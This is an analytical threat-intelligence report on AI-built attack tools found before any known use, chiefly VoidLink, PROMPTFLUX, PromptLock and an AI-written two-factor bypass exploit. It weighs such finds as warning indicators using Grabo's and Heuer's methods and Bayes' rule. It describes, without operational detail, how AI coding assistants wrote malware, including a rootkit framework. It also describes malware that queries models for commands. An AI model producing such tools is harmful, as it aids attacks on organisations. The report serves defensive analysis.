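# AI-built attack tools found before use, and what they say about future attacks

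## What it means to find an attack tool before it is used

Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence about attackers, their tools and their plans. Most of that evidence comes from attacks that have already happened. A company notices an intruder and calls in investigators, who recover whatever software the intruder left behind. Occasionally, researchers discover a tool for breaking into computers, or for controlling them afterwards, before any known use against a real victim. This is a pre-use find. Attackers may still have used the tool, because an attack can go unnoticed for months.

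Several attack tools recently found before use involve AI. One is VoidLink, a kit for controlling Linux servers. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) traced it to what was probably a single developer working with an AI coding assistant. The company had seen no real-world infections at that point, according to the cybersecurity news site Red Hot Cyber. How much such a find should raise expectations of an attack depends on how far the developer had got with the tool and why it has no victims.

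### Exploits, implants and the two uses of AI

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Exploits often get an attacker into a machine but do not keep the attacker there. To keep access, the attacker installs an implant, a program that stays on the machine and receives commands from a command-and-control server. A command-and-control framework combines the server software, implants and add-on modules that let one operator control many compromised machines. Malware is any software written to do harm. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

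An attack tool can be AI-built, AI-driven, or both. An AI-built tool is one whose code an AI model largely wrote. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that listed the users and computers on a company's network, which the security firm Huntress recovered from a break-in on June 3, 2026. Huntress saw marks of a language model in the script's unfilled placeholder for a server name, its several redundant fallback methods, and the excessive number of colours in its output. An AI-driven tool calls a model while it runs, to write code or choose its next step. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which queries a model for commands to gather a victim's documents and then runs whatever the model returns.

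AI-driven tools are easier to recognise because they have to carry their prompts, and often a key to a model provider's service, and researchers can search for both. Delamotte's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports a year-long search of old malware uploads that found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. The samples included some malicious programs that nobody had noticed before. An AI-built tool may carry no such trace. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), the company's analysts first took VoidLink for the work of a coordinated team, and they learned otherwise from the developer's security mistakes, not from the malware itself. The tools that researchers can identify as AI-built are therefore, to some extent, the ones with careless authors.

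### From building to wide use

An attacker who makes a new tool has to build it, test it and set up servers for it before using it on a first victim and then, perhaps, on many. The standard terms for these steps come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE groups the preparatory work under Resource Development, which covers making, buying or stealing what an attack needs, and now includes access to AI models.

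| Stage | What the attacker does | Closest ATT&CK technique | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Writes the code, or buys or steals it | Develop Capabilities; Obtain Capabilities | Requests to an AI model; half-finished code |
| Testing | Runs the tool on practice machines; checks whether antivirus products catch it | Develop Capabilities | Uploads to scanning services; debug logs |
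| Setting up servers | Rents or hijacks servers and loads the tool onto them | Acquire or Compromise Infrastructure; Stage Capabilities | Exposed folders; control servers coming online |
| First use | Runs the tool against one victim | Techniques outside Resource Development | An intrusion, or a blocked file |
| Wide use | Repeats the attack, or sells or shares the tool | Techniques outside Resource Development | Alerts from many organisations |

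A tool found before use falls in one of the first three rows, which are also the stages the eventual target is least able to watch. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020), a catalogue entry last revised in September 2026 that now mentions AI as a development aid, warns that much of this activity happens outside the target's view and that preventive controls do little against it. MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (2021) gives the same warning about tools already on servers.

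Attackers don't always go through the rows in order. Those who buy a tool skip the building, and many others keep building after they first use one. Google saw a Russian state group use PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine and later saw new, better-disguised versions. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes seven builds of a partly AI-written ransomware called FunkSec. Its author compiled them within six days in January 2025, and all seven turned up on customers' machines. Signs that a tool is still being developed are therefore poor evidence that nobody has used it yet.

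### How tools come to light early

Companies that run AI models can find an attack tool earlier than anyone else, because their account logs may record it while its author is still writing it. Google's 2025 report describes an Iranian state group that asked Gemini, Google's model, for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the campaign. But a company's logs cover only its own models. When Google's analysts found an AI-developed zero-day exploit in 2026, they did not believe Gemini had been involved. An author who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no logs with any company, though Check Point found in early 2026 that criminals who tried this mostly complained about the results and went back to commercial models.

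Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal to have it scanned for malware, and researchers constantly search its archive. A tool's author may upload it to see which antivirus products detect it. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, a university team did much the same with PromptLock, an AI-driven ransomware prototype, and neglected to mark the files as academic work. An employee at a company under attack may also upload a file, so a tool's presence on VirusTotal does not mean that it is unused.

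Defenders can find tools on a server when its owner leaves a folder open to the internet, as VoidLink's developer did. They also scan the internet for servers that carry an attacker's tools, but MITRE notes that this works where they already know what pattern to look for. A tool found on a server is usually past the building stage, since somebody has put it on a machine that can reach victims.

Tools in a public code repository such as GitHub are a different case, because they aren't hidden. RAPTOR, which turns an AI coding assistant into a security-testing agent, is a legitimate project that well-established researchers published openly, and Check Point reports that criminals discuss it on their forums. For a tool like this, the useful evidence is who adopts it, since its developers aren't planning an attack.

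Leaks and seizures tend to produce the fullest material. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* began with a data dump that contained source code, compiled programs and the scripts for installing them. When police seize a server or laptop, they may also get the owner's messages and victim records, which can immediately show whether anyone has used the tool. But police usually seize machines from people they already suspect, so tools found through seizures come disproportionately from people with a record of attacks.

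### Why a tool might have no victims

Perhaps the owner has not used the tool yet. Unfinished code is weak evidence of this. Google's analysts judged PROMPTFLUX, a program that uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus products will not recognise it, to be in development or testing. Its author had switched off some incomplete features and limited the number of calls to the model, and the program could not yet compromise a victim's device. Its file names, one of which resembled the installer for a screen recorder, suggested that the author meant to trick people into running it. Changes over time, such as new modules, control servers coming online or an advertisement with a price, are better evidence than any single copy. Check Point Research thought, based on VoidLink's design and documentation, that its makers intended to sell it. If so, the first user would be an unknown customer.

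A tool that appears unused may have been used without anyone noticing. Security companies rely on telemetry, the data that their products send back from customers' machines, and each company sees only its own. Unit 42 published its report in August 2026, but the records it searched for AI-linked malware ended in June 2025 and came only from Palo Alto Networks' customers. A sample missing from those records could have been on non-customers' machines, or on customers' machines after June 2025. One-off AI-written scripts are even harder to spot, because antivirus products that match files against known malware have nothing to match; the script that Huntress recovered came to light only through the break-in. Signs of unseen use would include stolen files on the tool's server, logs of unfamiliar machines connecting to it, uploads of the same file by unrelated organisations, or a match when a company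 searches its old telemetry for the tool. Finding none of these is some evidence that the tool wasn't used, but how strong it is depends on how widely the searchers could look.

A third possibility is that the author never meant it for crime. Researchers write proofs of concept, code that shows an attack is possible without carrying one out. Red teams, people hired to attack an organisation with its permission in order to test its defences, write tools that look just like criminal ones. Unit 42 lists the signs it found in such samples:

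- settings that aim the tool at the author's own machine or at private network addresses
- long debugging logs
- a ransom address from which nobody could ever collect the money
- folder names containing words like "research"
- a single upload, from a university or a security research organisation

A company testing its own defences leaves another pattern. It uploads the same file several times in a short period, often during office hours.

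I would not lean on these signs too heavily.

Most signs that a tool is not a criminal's show only that it was not ready for a victim when someone made that copy. Unit 42 says that no working criminal would leave verbose debugging logs on, but PROMPTFLUX logged the model's answers, and Google thought its file names were typical of people who attack for money. A tool aimed at private network addresses could also belong to a thief testing it at home. An author who comes forward is much better evidence. ESET (2025), which found PromptLock, had suspected that it was a proof of concept or unfinished work, and this became fairly clear once the academics behind it got in touch. The Hacker News (2025) mentions no such author in its account of MalTerminal, a program that has GPT-4 write ransomware code on demand. MalTerminal may be a proof of concept or a red team's tool, and there is no evidence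 of its use.

Finally, somebody may have stopped the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes criminals who planned to use an AI-developed zero-day exploit against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration program, provided the attacker already had a valid password. Google alerted the program's maker and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. A stronger claim would be hard to support, because nobody can observe the attack that would have happened. This explanation is well supported when there is evidence of a plan, a working tool and an intervention before the planned date. An intervention can also come when a tool has so far gone unused for another reason. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, so the tool's lack of victims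 since then is little evidence of what its author would have done.

### Three questions that reports often merge

People who write about these finds often switch between three questions without saying so: whether anyone will use this particular tool, whether other people will build similar ones, and whether AI-enabled attacks are rising overall. The answers can be very different for the same find.

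Whether anyone will use an attack tool depends on its author and on anyone else who can get a copy, so it matters a lot why the tool has had no victims. The NYU researchers who built PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, did not plan to extort anybody. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the case as a "hazard" and not an "incident" because harm was credible but had not occurred.

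The developer's intentions matter much less to whether others will build something similar. A harmless prototype can show that a method works just as well as a criminal one can, and ESET made roughly this argument about PromptLock. Check Point goes further with RAPTOR, arguing that because the design is public and criminals are discussing it, some of them are probably testing their own versions in private. That is a reasonable guess, but discussing a design on a forum takes little effort, and Check Point's own digest found that most forum users were still typing crude requests into chatbots.

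Knowing whether AI-enabled attacks are rising requires a count of attacks over time, which neither a single tool nor a large collection of files can provide. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found more than 22,000 distinct files that matched its AI-focused detection rules between February 2025 and February 2026. That figure measures how much AI-marked code reaches malware repositories, which include both researchers' experiments and criminals' work. Attacks could also rise without anyone finding a tool before it is used, if attackers mostly write throwaway scripts and use them the same day.

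Check Point's reports on VoidLink show how easily evidence that a tool can be built is confused with evidence that such tools are being used in attacks. The company presented VoidLink as evidence that an era of advanced AI-generated malware had begun, and two months later wrote that AI-assisted malware development "has reached operational maturity", based largely on the same tool. VoidLink is good evidence that a skilled developer can build such a tool quickly with AI, which bears on whether others will, but it doesn't measure attacks. Google's 2025 report handles this better, at least in its table of AI-driven and related malware, which labels three of the five entries "observed in operations" and two "experimental". The February 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), refers to "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept". Calling a proof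 of concept an early indicator implies that attacks tend to follow, which can be tested against past cases.

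## How warning analysts weigh capability against intent

*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing to attack, and an indication as information that somebody is actually taking that step. Cynthia Grabo specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980 and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, with examples mostly from the Second World War and the Cold War. For a computer attack, renting a control server is an indicator, and a report that a particular server came online last Tuesday is an indication. A university's proof of concept is neither, because the researchers aren't preparing to attack anyone, but it can still change a forecast if attackers tend to copy such work.

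### Planning against what an opponent can do

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate what the enemy can do and leave aside what the enemy intends. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a CIA article, describes the division of labour behind the rule. The intelligence officer works out the enemy's capabilities, and the commander checks each available plan against all of them, so neither has to guess which one the enemy will choose.

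The Korean War shows what can happen when commanders ignore the rule. In late 1950, American and allied forces advanced towards the Chinese border, assuming that China did not intend to intervene, and prepared no defences in case it did. China attacked in force on November 26. Grabo directly attributes the near-disaster that followed to the failure to plan for what the Chinese army could do.

Even so, she thought the rule was wrong for analysts who advise governments. Officials want to know what will happen, and after a surprise they are rarely satisfied to hear that someone had mentioned the possibility. Capabilities also aren't reliably easier to judge than intentions. China had probably moved at least twice as many troops into Manchuria as most analysts estimated, and later in the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. During the Vietnam War, analysts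 had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to supply its units in the South through Laos, but they struggled to estimate how much was getting through.

Grabo inferred intent largely from capability. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could see an enormous Allied force gathering in Britain, and the only reasonable conclusion was that the Allies meant to use it. States rarely pay for such an expensive build-up unless they expect to fight. Political evidence also matters, but it means little without the forces to back it up. For example, China put out violent propaganda about Lebanon in 1958, when it had no means of acting there.

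The warning analyst Cynthia Grabo suggested five questions for judging whether a state will attack. Are its leaders committed to the goal? Could force achieve it? Do they have the forces, or will they soon? Have the alternatives run out? Is the risk tolerable? An attack is likely if the answer to all five is a firm yes, and less likely with each no. The questions work well for the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 but less well for Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. Israel judged, mostly correctly, that Egypt could not win, but Egypt's president expected to gain politically even if the attack failed militarily.

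### What changes when the capability is software

Several groups have tried to apply this method to computer attacks. An article in Small Wars Journal draws on Grabo's framework and argues that defenders can treat cyber threats much like other concealed attacks. In 2018, INSA, an American association for intelligence and national security professionals, complained that many organisations focused too narrowly on threats and techniques they already knew. It proposed that they break an attack they expect into indicators and watch for those continuously, according to MeriTalk's *INSA Releases Framework for Better Cyber Threat Sharing*.

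Adoption was slow. *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (Lilly, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) reported that NATO agencies and member governments were generally unhappy that they mostly reacted to cyber incidents after the fact, and that there was no generally accepted practice for warning of them. *Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (Kolva, Ante and Folk, 2023) made intent central to warning.

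Grabo's inference from capability to intent depends on preparations being expensive or difficult, as moving an army to a border is. Many people write attack software to learn, to show off or to test a client's defences, and VoidLink probably took only one developer and an AI coding assistant. As tools get easier to build, more people will build them for these reasons, and a working tool becomes weaker evidence that its author means to use it. Steps that still cost money or risk arrest, such as buying a stolen password for a particular company, are stronger evidence of intent.

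Copying weakens the inference further. A tank can be in only one place at a time, and only its owner can send it into battle, but if a tool's source code leaks, anyone who downloads it has much the same tool on the same day. The author's intentions then no longer matter much, and arresting the author doesn't remove the copies.

Analysts also can't count software the way they count tanks. A recovered file could be the only copy or one of thousands, and two files that look different may be builds of the same program. Attackers can rewrite their code within days, sometimes in response to a security company's report on it, so an assessment of what a tool can do goes out of date quickly.

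A tool is only part of a capability. Grabo points out that an army's capability can be high or nonexistent depending on whether supplies have reached its troops. Similarly, the exploit that Google reported in May 2026 was useless without a valid password, and a ransomware author needs a way into the victim's network and a way to collect the ransom.

Taken literally, then, the military rule would overwhelm a defender. Thousands of people could attack almost any company with tools that already exist, and the company can't prepare separately for each of them. The rule works when one easy measure removes a capability from everyone who has it. A software maker that learns of an exploitable flaw should fix it without waiting to find out whether anyone plans to use it. The rule also makes sense for the worst dangers, which Grabo says can justify action even when they are improbable. In *Anticipating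 and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) make a related argument for early warning about new technologies in general, because once they are in circulation, it may be too late to shape how people use them.

Most other decisions require defenders to rank threats, which means judging who is likely to do what. Grabo's five questions are not much help with criminals. An extortionist has no negotiations to exhaust before attacking, and the answers to the questions about motive and risk are nearly always yes, so they can't show when an attack is coming.

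Grabo did not think intelligence agencies could predict coups and assassinations, which people plot in secret and sometimes alone. She called them somewhat less predictable than tornadoes. A lone developer with an AI model is more like an assassin than like the Soviet army, so analysts may be able to warn that a kind of attack is becoming more likely without being able to say who will attack or when.

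### What makes an indicator good

A good indicator appears before most attacks, seldom appears when no attack is coming, and leaves enough time to respond. The first criterion concerns the share of attacks that the indicator precedes, which differs from how often an attack follows the indicator. For example, nearly all attackers test their tools, so testing precedes nearly every attack. But security researchers test theirs too, and most tests don't lead to an attack.

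Grabo told analysts to judge how often a sign appears without an attack by asking how rare it is and whether it had happened in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. Those crises show what tension looks like when no war follows. A study of known attacks cannot show how often attack tools are built but not used, because it leaves out the unused tools.

Some military steps, such as full national mobilisation, almost never happen except in preparation for war. Few steps involving attack software show hostile intent as clearly, because red teams deliberately imitate criminals' preparations. One that does is offering to sell access to a real company's network without that company's permission.

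Lead time is the time between an indicator and the event it warns of. Intelligence agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but most gave this up because the timing varied too much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on August 20–21, 1968 had been mobilised and sent to the border in early May. In 1956, the Soviet army completed all its preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in a few days. An indicator whose lead time varies this much can support a forecast for the year but is little help in deciding when to call in extra staff. Even if the lead time is known precisely, one day is too short for a company that needs two weeks to install a patch.

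Missing signs also count if someone could have seen them. Grabo separates true negative indications, where analysts have established that an expected step did not happen, from a lack of information. For example, an absence of reports about an attacker's private server is not reassuring if nobody can see into it.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Analysts also need a way to combine a sign with what they already know. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, describes one called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every explanation they can think of, list the evidence, and use a grid to compare each piece of evidence with each explanation. They then look for the evidence that best separates the explanations. For a tool with no known victims, an advertisement with a price would separate criminal work from research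 far better than debugging logs, which researchers and criminals both leave in unfinished programs.

A report from the National Academies criticized this method for giving no weight to how plausible each explanation was before the evidence arrived. That starting plausibility should come from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of similar cases. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book, warns that people commonly ignore base rates. When an event seems unique, they imagine a story that leads to it and judge its probability by how easily the story comes to mind. A recovered attack tool makes the story of an attack very easy to imagine because the weapon already exists.

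Bayes' rule gives the base rate its proper weight. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attack 10 in every 100 companies of a certain kind each year. Researchers find a tool configured for the company's network before 60% of the attacks. They also find one for 10% of the companies that nobody attacks. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. When researchers find a tool, the odds of an attack rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%.

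Counting companies gives the same answer. Of the 10 companies that criminals attack, 6 had a find beforehand, as did 9 of the 90 that they don't attack. An attack therefore follows 6 of the 15 finds, or 40%. If criminals attacked only 1 company in 100, the same find would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to just under 6%. The find is equally good evidence in both cases, but a forecaster who doesn't know the base rate can't tell which probability is right.

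*Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, a CIA article, describes a trial in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, while a computer updated the running odds. In principle, this separated their opinion of the latest evidence from their opinion of the whole question. Grabo reports the objection that analysts who dislike where the odds are heading will adjust their ratios.

Grabo also reports two attempts to apply the rule to old crises. One gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of major Chinese intervention in Korea by mid-November 1950. The other put the odds against Soviet strategic missiles being in Cuba at more than 3 to 1 in mid-September 1962. It had the odds at even by about October 7, roughly a week before the United States found the missiles. The results are encouraging, but the people who produced them already knew what had happened. Grabo warns that such exercises can mislead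 if they leave out the irrelevant and false reports that analysts faced at the time.

Multiplying ratios together also assumes that each item of evidence adds something new. Check Point, Elastic and several news sites all wrote about VoidLink, but their reports concern one tool. A forecaster who multiplied the odds once for each report would badly overstate the evidence.

### Putting a forecast into words

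Forecasts lose information when analysts put them into words. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, found that colleagues who had written estimates together understood words such as "probable" quite differently. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, tries to prevent this in their reports with its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203. The directive ties each term to a range of probabilities, shown here with the equivalent odds.

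| Term | Probability | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 1 to 99, up to 1 to 19 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 1 to 19, up to 1 to 4 |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 1 to 4, up to 9 to 11 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 9 to 11, up to 11 to 9 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 11 to 9, up to 4 to 1 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 4 to 1, up to 19 to 1 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 19 to 1, up to 99 to 1 |

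Likelihood is separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. ODNI forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence because readers confuse them. An analyst might write that criminals are unlikely to use a certain tool within six months, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence in this judgment is low because only one company has searched for victims. The directive also asks analysts to name the indicators that would change their minds, and to make difficult judgments even when they might be wrong. But it has never defined "low" or "high" confidence, and agencies have used the terms inconsistently as a result, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff.

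The scale of verbal probabilities is too coarse for rare events. If finding a tool raises the probability of an attack from 1% to nearly 5%, the risk has grown almost fivefold, but the analyst would write "almost no chance" both times. The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, where many forecasts about a particular tool and victim belong, so numbers are better for rare events.

Security companies' reports often describe likelihood without a number or a defined term. Google's statement that its discovery "may have prevented" an exploit's use is properly cautious, but "may" fits almost any probability. Grabo describes a similar habit among intelligence analysts, who would argue that an attack was improbable and then add that they could not totally discount it, so that they could claim to have predicted whatever happened.

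### When a warning prevents the attack

A successful warning often prevents the event that would have shown it to be right. This warning paradox arises because warning is meant to prompt a response that will address, prevent or mitigate a threat, as a monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) describes it. If researchers find an exploit and the software's maker fixes the flaw before anyone attacks, the record will contain a discovery but no attack. Grabo observed that intelligence agencies get no credit in such cases, and that some people may say there was never any threat.

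The paradox distorts any attempt to learn from past finds. If researchers counted every find without an attack as a false alarm, the fastest defenders would look like the worst forecasters, but if they counted each one as a prevented attack, they could never judge an alarm to be wrong.

An analyst can still score a warning of this kind if its author wrote down a specific forecast before anyone intervened. The best forecasts give separate probabilities for what happens with and without a response. For example, an analyst might put the chance that criminals use an exploit within 90 days at 30% if the flaw stays open and at 5% if the maker releases a patch within a week. If the patch comes out in time, analysts can check only the 5% forecast against what happens. Criminals could still use the exploit against customers who are slow to install the patch.

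Analysts may be able to check parts of a warning even if the attack never comes. Seized messages could show whether the group had picked a target, set a date and got the tool working. The absence of an attack also does not show that one was unlikely. Grabo gives the example of the Cuban crisis, when the United States did not attack the missile bases because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings fall on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. On that view, an analyst who correctly identified the attacker and the method but got the month wrong should get partial credit.

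Cases in which nobody intervened are the most direct evidence of what stopped tools would have done, but they are not a fair sample. Defenders usually act fastest on the tools they consider most dangerous, so the tools they leave alone are likely to be less dangerous than average. The attack rate among those tools is probably lower than it would have been among the others without intervention.

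## AI-built tools reported before any known attack

To estimate how often AI-built tools lead to attacks after researchers find them, we need to know which tools were still unused when they were found. Four cases from August 2025 to November 2026 show that this is hard to establish, even when researchers have a copy of the tool.

### VoidLink and the open folder

In December 2025, Check Point Research found a small group of Linux programs it had not seen before. Many still contained debug symbols, which are labels that help developers trace errors. Attackers normally remove them before using a tool. The programs also varied widely, and the analysts concluded that they were still being developed.

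Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (January 13, 2026) describes a nearly complete kit. It had an implant for Linux cloud servers, a working control server and a Chinese-language dashboard with 37 add-on modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and erasing logs. But one module did nothing, and another could not have worked in the form the analysts found.

Check Point had seen no infections and did not know what VoidLink was for. It might have been a product for legitimate security testing, a tool for the criminal market or a commission from a single customer. The analysts were more confident that its makers were highly skilled in several programming languages. In a shorter post, Check Point Research compared the planning and investment behind VoidLink to those of professional attackers. The January 13 report does not mention AI.

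A week later, Check Point Research published a very different account. The developer had worked in TRAE, a code editor with an AI assistant that automatically saves parts of the user's instructions in helper files. The developer had apparently copied those files, along with the source code, to a server folder that anyone on the internet could open.

In the saved instructions, written in Chinese, the developer asked the model for a design and a work plan and referred it to some existing code. The earliest planning document, dated November 27, 2025, set out 20 weeks of work for three teams. According to a test report from the same folder, VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code by December 4. Someone had also uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal by then, which supports the December date independently of the developer's files, but nothing outside those files supports the start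 date.

The helper files are the best evidence of AI's role, since the coding assistant produced them automatically and the developer had no obvious reason to fake them. The speed of VoidLink's development also points to AI. Check Point's analysts saw it gain features much faster than planned, and 88,000 lines in a week is more than 12,000 a day. Check Point also considered the plan's tidy formatting and exhaustive detail typical of a language model. This is weaker evidence, because a person could have a model write the plan and then write the code by hand. But the source code followed the plan's coding rules almost exactly, and no small team could have typed that much code in a week.

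Check Point was less sure that VoidLink had only one developer, and wrote that this was "likely". The three teams appear to have existed only in the plan. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, wrote in its own analysis that development seemed to be split into teams.

### Building VoidLink a second time

Check Point also tried to repeat the work. Its analysts gave the recovered documents to a model in the standard edition of TRAE and told it to implement the plan one sprint (a short block of planned work) at a time. The plan set out what each sprint had to deliver, and the model wrote tests to check that it had done so. The resulting code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. The choice of model affected the code's quality and style, but the documents were so detailed that they left little to interpretation.

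The experiment shows that an ordinary AI coding tool can turn these documents into this kind of software. There is now less reason to doubt that a model could write a rootkit framework, or that it would do so when asked. (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's files and activity from the machine's owner.) The experiment is weaker evidence that a model did write VoidLink, because skilled programmers working from the same documents would probably have produced similar code.

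The rebuild is also weak evidence of how much skill the original developer needed, because Check Point's analysts started from a finished design. They noted that the developer still has to do the testing, put the parts together and refine the specifications. They don't report how long the rebuild took in total or how much of VoidLink they completed. A novice with the same AI assistant but without the documents might have made much less progress.

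Whether others could build something similar therefore depends partly on who else copied the folder while it was open. The plan may be more useful to an imitator than the code, since a model can use the plan to write a new version that antivirus products don't recognise.

### Victims from before the start date

After Check Point's reports, Cisco Talos wrote that it knew of multiple victims of VoidLink, the earliest from September 2025. It attributed the activity to a group it calls UAT-9921, which it believes has operated since at least 2019. Most victims were technology companies, and some were in financial services. The group got into servers with passwords it already had or through flaws in Java-based software. It then installed VoidLink and used the servers to look for further targets. Talos did not see the group using AI tools during the break-ins.

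| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Earliest known victims | Cisco Talos |
| November 27, 2025 | Date on the earliest planning document | Check Point Research |
| December 4, 2025 | Test report counts more than 88,000 lines; compiled copy already on VirusTotal | Check Point Research |
| December 2025 | Analysts notice the first samples | Check Point Research |
| January 13, 2026 | First public report, with no known infections | Check Point Research |
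| January 2026 | Latest known activity against victims | Cisco Talos |

Going by these dates, the group was using VoidLink more than two months before its developer is supposed to have started work. Talos attributes the discrepancy to there being two versions. It judged that the group was using version 1.0, while the documents Check Point recovered concern version 2.0.

Some of Check Point's evidence fits this. The developer's instructions pointed the model to existing code, so some code existed before November 27. Most of the modules Check Point listed also have "v3" in their file names, which could mean that there were earlier versions, although developers number files in different ways.

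Check Point described the existing code as a thin skeleton that the model then rewrote from end to end, but a thin skeleton could not have done what Talos describes, which includes hiding intruders on other people's servers. Perhaps the developer gave the model only a small part of version 1.0. Or perhaps Check Point underestimated how much code the developer already had, in which case some of the 88,000 lines may have been older and the week's work was less remarkable. Either way, "concept to working tool in under a week" overstates the achievement, because the developer was producing a second version and had probably learned a good deal from the first.

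Whether VoidLink counts as a pre-use find also depends on whether its versions are treated as one tool. If they are, it doesn't count, because attackers had used it for about three months before Check Point saw it. If they are separate tools, version 2.0 counts because it has no known victims. The known victims belong to version 1.0, whose reliance on AI nobody has documented in the same detail. It makes sense to separate the versions when judging whether AI-built tools get used, but not when predicting whether version 2.0 will be used, because people who already attack companies with version 1.0 are likely users of its successor.

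Talos could not rule out that the whole campaign was a red-team exercise. VoidLink, whose design Talos called "defense contractor grade", records every action its operators take and has three levels of access, the lowest of which only lets a person watch. Criminals seldom need these features, but a company whose lawyers or clients want to check its work might.

The group scanned whole blocks of network addresses, which Talos took as a sign that it had no particular targets. A red team normally has permission to attack a particular organisation, so I think real attacks are more likely than an exercise. The victims could settle this by checking whether they had hired a red team.

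It is also unclear how close the group was to the developer. Talos found that the operators had source code for VoidLink's kernel modules, which run at the core of the operating system, and tools for controlling implants without the usual server, and took this as a sign of inside knowledge. The data dump that Elastic Security Labs came across included the kernel rootkit's source code, so at least some of this code was somewhere outsiders could find it. If others could get it as early as September, having a copy would be weaker evidence of a connection to the developer. The installation scripts in the dump show that somebody had prepared to install the rootkit, but not on whose machines.

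Talos called VoidLink a "near-production-ready proof of concept" in the same report that described the tool's victims. The label evidently referred to how finished the software was, so readers who took "proof of concept" to mean "unused" would be wrong.

### The exploit that criminals planned to use

Google's discovery in May 2026 began when Google Threat Intelligence Group saw several prominent cybercriminals planning together to attack many organisations at once. Its analysts examined the exploits linked to the plan and found a Python script that took advantage of a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web page.

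The script skipped two-factor authentication, the second login step, but still needed a valid password. To use it on a large scale, the criminals would have needed many valid logins for that program, so there were fewer possible victims than organisations running it. Google's account of the flaw gives neither number.

Google had no record of the criminals' prompts, so it had to infer AI's part from the script. The script contained long explanatory notes of the kind found in teaching material, detailed help menus and an orderly textbook layout. It also gave the flaw a made-up score on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Nobody outside the group was supposed to know about the flaw, so there was no published score to copy. A criminal has little reason to invent one, but a language model imitating professional security reports might well do so.

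Google concluded from this, with high confidence, that the criminals had used a model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence is stronger for the exploit. The notes and layout show how the script was written, but a person could have found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a model to write the script.

Google infers AI's role in the discovery from the type of flaw. The program's developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Common automated tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, and this flaw involved neither. Language models are better than those tools at noticing when one piece of code contradicts the purpose of another. Experienced human reviewers are too, so the type of flaw doesn't show whether a person or a model found it.

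### Inferring AI authorship from code

The same Google report describes two other programs whose code showed signs of AI use. Both were used against Ukrainian organisations in attacks that Google linked to Russia. In CANFAIL, comments in the code described certain blocks as unused. Google thought that the attackers had asked a model for filler to hide the program's purpose, and that the model had labelled the filler as unused. LONGSTREAM's code checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, which was unrelated to what the program did.

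Signs like these are stronger evidence of AI authorship when human authors rarely leave them. CANFAIL's comments are strong evidence because a person trying to mislead analysts would be unlikely to label the decoys. Neat layout and thorough notes are much weaker evidence, since models learned that style from human code and many people still write that way, particularly when they write tools for others to use. An invented severity score is somewhere in between.

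Analysts can also fail to recognize that a tool was built with AI. An attacker can delete comments that point to AI in a few minutes, and many programs lose their comments anyway when the source code is compiled. In its digest for early 2026, Check Point Research warned that capable developers who use AI are hard to count because they leave far fewer traces on open forums.

Tools called "AI-built" also vary widely in how much AI helped. A model may have designed and written nearly everything, as with VoidLink, or tidied up a script for a programmer who could have managed alone. Forecasters can learn much about what AI has made possible only from the first kind. The code's style doesn't show which kind a tool is, because a model leaves the same notes and menus whether it rewrites a human's script or writes one from scratch.

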